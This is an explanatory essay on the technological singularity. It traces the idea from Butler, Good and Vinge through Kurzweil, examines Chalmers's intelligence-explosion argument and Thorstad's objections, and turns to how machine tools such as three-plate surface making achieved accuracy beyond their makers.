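# The technological singularity: lessons from past tool-making and the limits of self-improving technology

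## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which self-improving technology surpasses human ability and change becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. In most versions, the technology is artificial intelligence (AI). People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it designs a better one still, and the process continues without them. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its current name in the early 1980s. The idea itself is much older, and people use the name to mean different things.

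The term "technological singularity" is used for at least three claims. The acceleration claim is that technological progress is getting faster and will continue to do so until it transforms human life. The unpredictability claim is that there is some point after which the future cannot be predicted by anyone living before it. The intelligence-explosion claim is about a cause: machines that can design machines will design better ones, which will then design even better ones.

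A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Progress could speed up for centuries with people doing all the inventing. A large nuclear war would make the future unpredictable without any new technology. An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of slow progress, if someone then happened on the right design. The claims can also conflict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, argued in 2007 that the unpredictability claim rules out such forecasts. Charts of rising computer speeds, the most common exhibit in these debates, are relevant mainly to acceleration and much less to the other two claims.

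### Loops and self-improvement

In a feedback loop, the output of a process returns as part of its input. When a microphone is close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound. Within a second or so this builds into a howl, which levels off when the amplifier reaches its maximum power.

Self-improvement is a narrower concept, in which a system changes itself to do its job better. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat on its first run and takes a shorter route on its second has improved itself. But the map does not make the robot better at drawing maps, and the robot stops improving after a few runs.

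In recursive self-improvement, each improvement also raises the ability to make the next one. When a child learns to read, for example, each word they master makes it easier to guess the next unfamiliar word from the sentence around it, so reading speeds up learning to read. Children's progress still levels off, because recursion alone does not determine how far a process will go. That depends on how much each round adds and on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one version to its successor.

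### Why a term from mathematics?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable answer. One example is the number 1 divided by the number of hours left until noon. At eleven o'clock the answer is 1, six minutes before noon it is 10, and 36 seconds before noon it is 100. At noon the formula divides by zero and has no answer. Any quantity that grows without limit as a definite time approaches, as this one does, has a mathematical singularity. Physicists meet something similar in black holes. The equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there. A horizon surrounds the centre, and no signal from behind it can get out.

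Writers on technology borrowed the ideas of a breakdown and a horizon more than the idea of infinity. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge compared the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity*). Ten years later he called it a point where our old models fail and "a new reality rules". In the same essay he wrote of an "exponential runaway", but an exponential curve, like that of savings at a fixed rate of interest, has a finite value on every date. So a technological singularity does not need a mathematical one. Machines could pass human ability, and the human ability to keep up with them, at a finite speed.

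### From Butler to Kurzweil

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of the Englishman Samuel Butler, who later worked the same ideas into his novel *Erewhon*. Butler argued that people are making the machines that will succeed them as rulers of the earth. He wrote that machines are advancing much faster than animals and plants, and that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He also thought that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will one day serve machines as intellect serves us.

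Butler even noticed that machinery already had a part in "begetting machinery", but machines still depended on people to build, feed and repair them. Although he allowed that they might some day reproduce unaided, he thought that day very remote. The takeover in his letter is gradual rather than explosive. It happens "in the course of ages" because people become dependent on machines, and he does not suggest that the machines become good at engineering. He also treats the future as knowable, describing it in comic detail, down to the kind treatment that humans can expect as domestic animals, before calling for the destruction of every machine on earth.

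The term "singularity" comes from a conversation between John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on early computers, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. After von Neumann died in 1957, Ulam described the conversation in an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

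This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though writers often treat it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam gave no date for the talk and did not say which of them supplied the word "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he had described his first draft of the article as "written in haste". In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity takes almost every possible value instead of settling down or simply growing. It is unclear whether either man had this meaning in mind. Just before the sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science. Ulam described von Neumann's work on computing and automata elsewhere in the obituary, but this passage makes only the acceleration claim, with the acceleration ending in a break, and does not mention thinking machines.

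The idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who developed it in talks in 1962 and 1963 and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Whether the explosion is certain depends on premises that Good mostly left unstated. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

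Good expected the explosion to change society "in an unimaginable way", which hints at unpredictability, but he did not develop the idea. He did not use the word singularity or base his case on a history of accelerating progress, and he did not say how long each generation of machines would take or how fast the explosion would be. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but Good was not simply an enthusiast. A few pages later, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much. He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might also make the human race redundant.

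His date was wrong. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His sketch of the machine has lasted better: a very large artificial neural network, fluent in ordinary language, which learns partly from reward and punishment. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might link the artificial neurons.)

By his own account, Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the *Omni* piece followed. In that piece he worried mainly as a writer that, if minds greater than ours are coming soon, nobody can write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without an intervening nuclear war to hold progress back. He set out the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. There he combined accelerating progress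 with Good's runaway and concluded that people cannot foresee the future that follows (Vinge, 1993). He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His best argument that change would then come quickly was an analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would have a similar advantage over humans.

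Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's and Good's. He read von Neumann as describing normal progress, not superhuman intellect, and Ulam's text gives that reading limited support. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its worst consequence, that a superhumanly intelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

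Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen it will, because competition would defeat any ban, but he also described how it might fail to happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers supposed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times weaker than a brain, and hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. In notes from 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (2013), he raised an objection he considered stronger, that programmers might never learn to organise all that hardware. He half-jokingly proposed a law that each tenfold gain in hardware adds only a fixed amount to what software can do.

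Vinge also left the speed open. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff" would take decades or perhaps more than a century. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own works, includes a 2007 talk on what happens if the singularity does not occur. In practice, he did not treat the world after the singularity as completely unpredictable, since he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up for long. In an online debate with him in 1998, one participant remarked that ants can predict some of what humans do. That seems fair, and it suggests a weaker claim, that people could foresee some broad features of such a world but few of its details.

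Kurzweil made the idea famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which relies mostly on acceleration. He extrapolated from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a supposed tendency of technological change to grow exponentially, to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He stood by both dates in 2024. Vinge feared a sudden runaway, but Kurzweil expected a steady climb in which people merge with their machines and so keep up with them. He said explicitly that growth rates would stay finite, so he was not claiming a mathematical singularity. He also put little emphasis on unpredictability, since many pages of the book are forecasts.

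### Vinge's forecast against the record

Vinge opened his 1993 essay with the claim that "within thirty years" people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that was impressive at exams and writing but nowhere near surpassing people in all areas. Most readers in 1993 would have expected more than a good chatbot by 2023, so it is generous to defend the prediction by saying that Vinge promised only the means, and that large neural networks may yet turn out to have been the means.

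Vinge also gave a more specific version of his prediction. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, always with the date safely in the future, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still found the range reasonable. The event did not come before 2005, and as of October 2026 the range has four years left. Some heads of AI companies announced during 2026 that the singularity had begun. Vinge's test is the creation of minds beyond ours and then a runaway beyond our control, and that has not clearly happened. AI systems now beat people at a great many tasks, but people still direct the work of building the next ones.

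Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely easier than building AI from scratch, but so far stand-alone systems have gone further. He named a flattening of hardware progress as a symptom of a world without a singularity, and this has partly happened. Processor clock speeds stalled in the 2000s because chips ran too hot, but engineers kept packing in more transistors and running more processors side by side. In his 2003 notes, he rightly picked out the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel computing as one of two trends to watch, since neural networks are an example of it.

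### Followers and critics

The first organised enthusiasts were the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle around the philosopher Max More. He and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and its readers hoped that technology would lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence. Vinge's idea suited them. By the spring of 1994 the idea was common enough to joke about. The SF Dictionary quotes a passage from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* about an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly of the Singularity and see no point in working in doomed industries such as microelectronics.

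The Singularitarians not only looked forward to the singularity but also wanted to bring it about safely. Yudkowsky, a leading Singularitarian, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The institute held a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. Critics tend to use "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who believes the singularity is coming.

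To many outsiders, all this looked like religion. Glenn Zorpette made that charge in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to a June 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that people in every age have longed to escape death, and that computer enthusiasts now expected to do so by uploading their minds into machines. The singularity is therefore nicknamed "the rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of days. The British philosopher John Gray has likewise said the singularity resembles myths in which one great event interrupts history and transforms the world.

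In an interview quoted by Elon University, Vinge distinguished his own vision, which he called "very narrow", from the apocalyptic ones then circulating. He claimed only that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will follow soon after. Neither he nor Good promised salvation. Good was unsure whether the machine's value was positive or negative, and Vinge listed human extinction among the outcomes and said that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. Besides, a motive for believing something is not evidence against it. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, but that had no bearing on whether an aeroplane would work.

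The religious reading does give some reason to doubt the predicted dates. Someone who hopes not to die has a motive to place the singularity within his own lifetime and to read the evidence favorably. That suspicion applies far more to Kurzweil, who hopes for radically longer life, than to Good.

The rest of IEEE Spectrum's special report, *The Singularity* (2008), was less of a polemic against believers than its introduction. The editors invited half a dozen people who had worked on subjects such as consciousness, robotics and economics, most of whom had taken no public position on the idea (Nanowerk, 2008). In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) disputed the claim that technological progress is accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics,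 nuclear power and the computer, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. He argued that the steep rise in productivity after 1750 reflects the spread of capitalism and should not be equated with technological progress. He also argued that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, must eventually meet physical limits.

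Nordmann's example of the grandmother is a useful corrective for anyone who judges all technology by computers, but it is a weak measurement because the result depends on who draws up the list of inventions. Readers filled the comments under the article with long lists of things invented since the 1950s. One of them, signing as TomC, wrote that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for the singularity, and that the real question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. Nordmann said almost nothing about that question, which is the larger gap in his argument. Vinge addressed it in his own essay for the issue. As Gizmodo quoted it, he based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, and partly on the rise of humans among the animals. A worm copies itself quickly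 without getting better at anything, and neither example is close to a machine designing its successor.

Academic philosophers and computer scientists discussed the subject at length in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the singularity a matter of faith. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argued that the singularity cannot happen, because what looks like exponential growth in nature or technology turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend a trend line to 2045, but much less so for Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument, which does not need the old trend to continue and requires only a machine that can do the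 work of the people who build it.

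## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

With its unstated steps filled in, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion runs as follows:

1. People will one day build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a better machine than itself.
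4. The same is true of its successor, and of every machine after that.
5. Each machine does build the best successor it can.
6. The improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good offers no support for his claims about the later machines beyond the word "unquestionably." Part of his conclusion also follows from his definition alone, since a machine that far surpasses every person has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything.

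The claim that the machine can design a better one is sound if a better machine is possible at all. People built the machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can build, and a designer better than people can improve on that. But each machine in a series can be better than the one before it while the series as a whole barely improves, because each improvement can be smaller than the last.

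### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then used three premises:

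- *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a much slower process than Vinge's hard takeoff. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war or a decision not to proceed, that stops intelligent systems from creating other intelligent systems they are able to create. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial.

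The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in an article for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels. The published paper does define them, but one definition relies on the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse, which nobody knows how to measure.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to copy its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and that anyone who concludes that it evolves easily must live on one of them. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary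 role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain has the same drawback, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Companies now use machine learning to build their most capable systems, so the premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

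### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise covers the step at which the explosion would happen. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

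Suppose the first AI+ scores 100 on some measure of intelligence and builds a successor that scores 110. The table gives the later scores, rounded to whole numbers, under three assumptions about the gains that follow.

| Generation | Each gain is 10% of the current score | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last gain | Each gain is half the last gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
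| 2 | 121 | 119 | 115 |
| 3 | 133 | 127 | 118 |
| 5 | 161 | 141 | 119 |
| 10 | 259 | 165 | 120 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 199 | 120 |

With proportionate gains, the score passes a hundred times its starting value in the 49th generation and keeps growing. With halving gains, the total improvement is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches but never exceeds 20 points. (If each percentage applies to the new score instead of the original one, the total approaches about 21.4 percent.) In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction r of the one before, the total can never exceed g/(1 − r). With a first gain of 10 points, that limit is 20 points when r is 0.5, 100 when r is 0.9, and 1,000 when r is 0.99.

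Diminishing returns can stop an intelligence explosion almost immediately or only after an elevenfold improvement, and they don't guarantee a ceiling. If the nth generation gains 10/n points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the score eventually passes any number, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to double.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to Chalmers that a series of shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it beats its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's worry remains in another form, because someone must now show that the next machine in the series will exist.

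Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++, perhaps a hundred. His evidence even for this is thin. He noted that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, and concluded that a small difference in design ability can make a large difference to the result.

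The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work, which suggests that intelligence and design ability differ. Thorstad also doubts that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms seem right. Chalmers said in 2012 that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

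### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, so he does not dispute the equivalence premise and concentrates on growth after that point. He and Chalmers sometimes have different speeds in mind. Thorstad suggests, for example, that doubling intelligence every two years may be too slow for an explosion. But at that rate intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is "soon after" by Chalmers's definition.

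Thorstad's first objection concerns the burden of proof. Growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence. This objection applies to the whole amplification premise but doesn't identify a step that fails. One possible reply is that the opposite view would also be surprising, since evolution would have had to stop by chance near the highest possible intelligence. Thorstad's argument is stronger, because growth could end at many points between the smartest person and AI++, and ending at one of them would be no great coincidence.

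Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the remaining fish are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. If AI research follows the same pattern, a designer who is 10 percent better will not produce a design that is 10 percent better, and the proportionality thesis fails.

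In the drug example, however, new medicines did not make chemists much cleverer, whereas in an intelligence explosion each new machine is a better researcher than the last. Thorstad answers that the scarcity of undiscovered ideas is a feature of the field, whoever does the research. That is true, but the number of discoveries also depends on the researcher's ability. He also acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include ideas that get harder to find. The objection succeeds only if the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, and a record of research by people is not enough to establish that.

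Chalmers argues that even if machines stop becoming more intelligent, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond any human, even if it reasoned no better than the geniuses did.

Bottlenecks are a problem for this fallback. If engineers cannot shorten one-tenth of a program's running time, the program can become at most ten times faster, even if they eliminate the rest. Thorstad applies this point to everything that better AI requires, including mines, factories and power stations. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, likewise argues that a test takes the same time however intelligent the designer is, with the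 main exception of purely digital work, where tests can run at computer speed.

The bottleneck objection casts more doubt on the amplification premise's claim that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+ than on whether AI++ will come at all. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic supports only a slowdown. Research that runs ten times faster does a century's work in a decade, which is fast enough for Chalmers's argument but too slow for a takeoff in days.

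Physical limits could stop growth altogether. Thorstad gives the example of computer chips, whose smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide and which overheat if too much power goes through them. If every route to better AI meets a similar limit, there will be a last machine in the series, and the amplification premise is false if that machine falls short of AI++. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist, but argues that they matter only if they are low, and that there is little reason to think the human brain is close to them.

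Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

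This is strong evidence against forecasts that treat faster chips as more intelligent machines, but weaker evidence against the proportionality thesis, which is about how designers compare with their designs and does not involve hardware. The straight line also depends partly on the chess rating scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds by ten.

Thorstad uses the history of chips against Nick Bostrom as well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. To get an explosion that outpaces ordinary exponential growth, he assumed that progress becomes easier as machines become more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that AI had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But chipmakers kept up their pace only by spending far more effort on each doubling,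 so the record points towards progress becoming harder. Bostrom also thought that a machine might improve quickly by absorbing a collection such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the library, and that it has taken humanity only so far. (No single person has read it all, which weakens the comparison.)

### If intelligence is not one quantity

Good and Chalmers write as though intelligence were a single quantity, like height. Some critics, including the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, doubt that it is. A person can be brilliant at mathematics and bad at judging other people, and a machine's abilities could be even more uneven. If intelligence is not a single quantity, then "more intelligent than the most intelligent person" has no clear meaning, and all three of Chalmers's premises are doubtful. Thorstad mentions this objection but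 does not rely on it.

Chalmers had anticipated this objection with a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that can be used to improve itself and another that people care about. The first might be programming, if better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. The second might be scientific reasoning, if it improves whenever programming improves enough. An explosion in programming ability would then lead to an explosion in scientific reasoning.

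This answers the objection but adds a factual premise that could be false, namely that the two abilities are linked. Machines might become superb programmers without getting any better at running a laboratory or ending a war. Chalmers replies that the link can be indirect, because a machine that lacks an ability might still be able to design another machine that has it. For example, an unhappy designer might be able to create happy machines. He leaves open how widely this applies, and concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

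### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers made his own list of ways the explosion might fail to happen. Three are structural: human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He considered shrinking gains the most serious of the three.

The possibility that people cannot start the process resembles an older idea of von Neumann's, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Von Neumann thought that machines below a "critical size" of complexity can build only simpler machines, whereas above it each machine can build a more complex one and the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues also report that current AI systems that revise their own work mostly stop improving after a few rounds.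 This shows diminishing returns, but these systems are not AI+, so it is weak evidence about what AI+ could do.

Chalmers calls a missing link between abilities a correlation obstacle. The other obstacles on his list are the defeaters proper, where the ability exists but goes unused. A war or an accident could wreck the technology, or energy and money could run short. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. The machines might decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they saw that a successor would not be in their interest.

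Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater, though he was far from sure there would be any defeater. Most of the cadets and staff he discussed this with at the US military academy at West Point thought the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first.

Some obstacles could be classed as either defeaters or structural obstacles. A machine that could design its successor but has no electricity to build it could be described as having an ability it cannot use, or as lacking the ability. The classification affects what a critic has to show. Defeaters do not refute Chalmers's conclusion, because he made an exception for them, but Good made no such exception, so a single successful ban would refute his "unquestionably".

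### What is logic and what is fact?

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers printed a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley had offered him. Suppose that people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. If Good's argument is better, it must be because of some fact about machines, such as that engineers can keep enlarging a computer but not a pupil's brain.

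Only a few of the argument's steps follow from logic and definitions alone. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines. A better designer can improve on the best work of a worse one, if an improvement is possible. Gains that never fall below some fixed size will eventually add up to any finite distance, including the distance from AI+ to AI++.

All the other steps raise factual questions: whether people can build AI and extend it to AI+, how long a generation takes, whether useful abilities improve along with the ability to design, and whether people or machines choose to stop. The most important question is whether the gains remain large enough for long enough. Yudkowsky takes the prospect of an explosion far more seriously than Thorstad does, but he also treats this as a question about growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks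 how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking, and describes the problem as open.

Thorstad has not shown that the proportionality thesis is false, because most of his examples come from human researchers, whose own abilities hardly changed as they worked. But neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives good evidence that the thesis would hold for fifty generations rather than five. Good's argument therefore shows that an intelligence explosion is possible if the facts are favourable, but measurement is needed to determine how probable it is.

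## How can a tool make a tool more accurate than itself?

Good's argument depends on machines that can make better machines. Engineers have already built one series of such machines, although at first sight it should not have worked. These were machine tools, the lathes and planing machines that cut metal parts for other machines.

A lathe spins a metal bar against a cutting tool. To cut a screw, gears link the bar to a long threaded rod, the lead screw, which pushes the tool along as the bar turns. If the lead screw's pitch, the distance from one thread to the next, is slightly too large near one end, the new screw will have the same fault in the same place. The lathe also adds its own errors, because the bar bends and the tool wears. So if a workshop built each new lathe around a screw cut on the last one, its lathes should get steadily worse. If every copy adds an independent error of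 typical size s, the added error after n generations is typically s√n, or ten times s after a hundred generations.

In an 1840 paper quoted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth pointed out that lathes and planing machines are "continually reproducing surfaces similar to their own", so any fault in them spreads to everything they make. He also explained in the paper how to make a flat surface without copying an existing one.

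### Accuracy and repeatability

Accuracy is how close a part or a measurement comes to the true shape or size. Repeatability is how close repeated results come to each other. A saw with its stop in the wrong place might cut every plank 3 mm short, which is repeatable but inaccurate. A saw with a loose stop might cut planks that are right on average but vary by 3 mm either way.

The first saw has a systematic error, which is the same every time, and the second has a random error. The systematic error is much easier to fix, since the carpenter only has to move the stop by 3 mm. But he has to know about it first, and repeating the same measurement will not reveal it. Averaging a hundred measurements reduces the random error to a tenth but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

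*Three Dimensional Metrology*, a history from the American standards institute NIST, describes a modern example. NIST researchers needed a coordinate measuring machine, which locates points on an object in three dimensions, to test ways of correcting errors. They chose a very good one from the Moore Special Tool company because most poor machines, though they had the most room for improvement, had large random errors that nobody could correct. The Moore machine's motions repeated to around 25 nanometres, roughly a three-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

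A crude machine that repeats its faults exactly can therefore lead to an accurate one, if someone can find out what the faults are. Comparing its work with something more accurate would reveal them, but the first makers of precision machines had no such standard.

### The three-plate method

Flat surfaces came first, because a cutter that slides along a crooked guide makes a crooked part. Measuring instruments need flat surfaces too. Michelson's interferometer measures lengths with light, and *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, noted that the instrument's accuracy depends directly on the flatness of the bed along which its parts slide.

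Grinding two metal plates together with an abrasive is an easy way to make them fit each other, but they may not end up flat. Chest of Books' *Finishing Of Surface Plates* explains that grinding usually makes the upper plate convex and the lower one concave, because the lower plate carries the weight of the upper.

Let a be the height of the centre of plate A above its rim, so that a dome has a positive value and a hollow has a negative one, and let b be the same for plate B. The plates fit when

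a + b = 0.

Two flat plates satisfy this equation, but so do a dome of 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and a hollow of 5 micrometres. With a third plate, C, that has to fit both of the others, there are three equations:

a + b = 0, b + c = 0, c + a = 0.

The first two equations give a = c. The third then becomes 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero. Three plates that fit in every pairing can't be domes or hollows, and checking this doesn't require a flat reference surface.

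All three pairings are necessary. If A and B are identical domes and C is the matching hollow, both A and B fit C perfectly. CircuitousRoot, an online guide to the literature on finishing metal by hand, warns against the common simplification that two plates must be flat if they both match a third. To correct this, it recommends *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970), by Wayne Moore of the company that built NIST's machine. Adding more plates isn't enough by itself. Four plates in a ring, each fitted only to its two neighbours, can remain alternately domed and hollow however long the fitting continues.

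The equations describe the finished plates but not how to make them. The best guide to making them is *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, part of a manual that the London toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel published in the 1840s. He picks the two pieces that have the same kind of error, corrects them by equal amounts until they fit each other, and then uses the third piece to judge the result. The table shows one round with invented numbers, in micrometres.

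| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fit, but neither is flat | −8 | +8 | not yet fitted |
| Fit C to A | −8 | +8 | +8 |
| Scrape B and C until they fit each other | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| Fit A to B | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In the third step, B and C are both domes, so they touch only in the middle, and the worker has to remove 16 micrometres between them. If he took exactly 8 from each, both would be flat. Instead he takes 9 from B and 7 from C, which leaves an error of 1 micrometre. A and C are now both slight domes, and the next round starts with them. If he divides the work just as evenly again, the error will fall to an eighth of a micrometre. His skill affects how quickly the plates improve, but he doesn't need to know in advance what a flat plate looks like.

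The method is harder to carry out on real plates. Holtzapffel thought three or four rounds would be enough for wooden straight-edges, but metal plates took much longer, partly because a worker who cuts too deep in one spot has to lower the rest of the surface to match. He also warned that the last rounds need the most care, since the plates can start to get worse without the worker noticing.

### A twist that passes the test

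The three equations don't account for the left-right reversal that occurs when two plates meet. Plates meet face to face, like the two halves of a closing book, so the left side of one touches the right side of the other. Swapping left and right doesn't change the shape of a dome, but it does change a twist.

In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Jim Ash uses three squares of paper to explain the problem. The top left and bottom right corners of each square are marked "high", and the other two "low". When one square closes over another, every high corner meets a low corner. Three plates with the same twist therefore fit in all three pairings, although none is flat.

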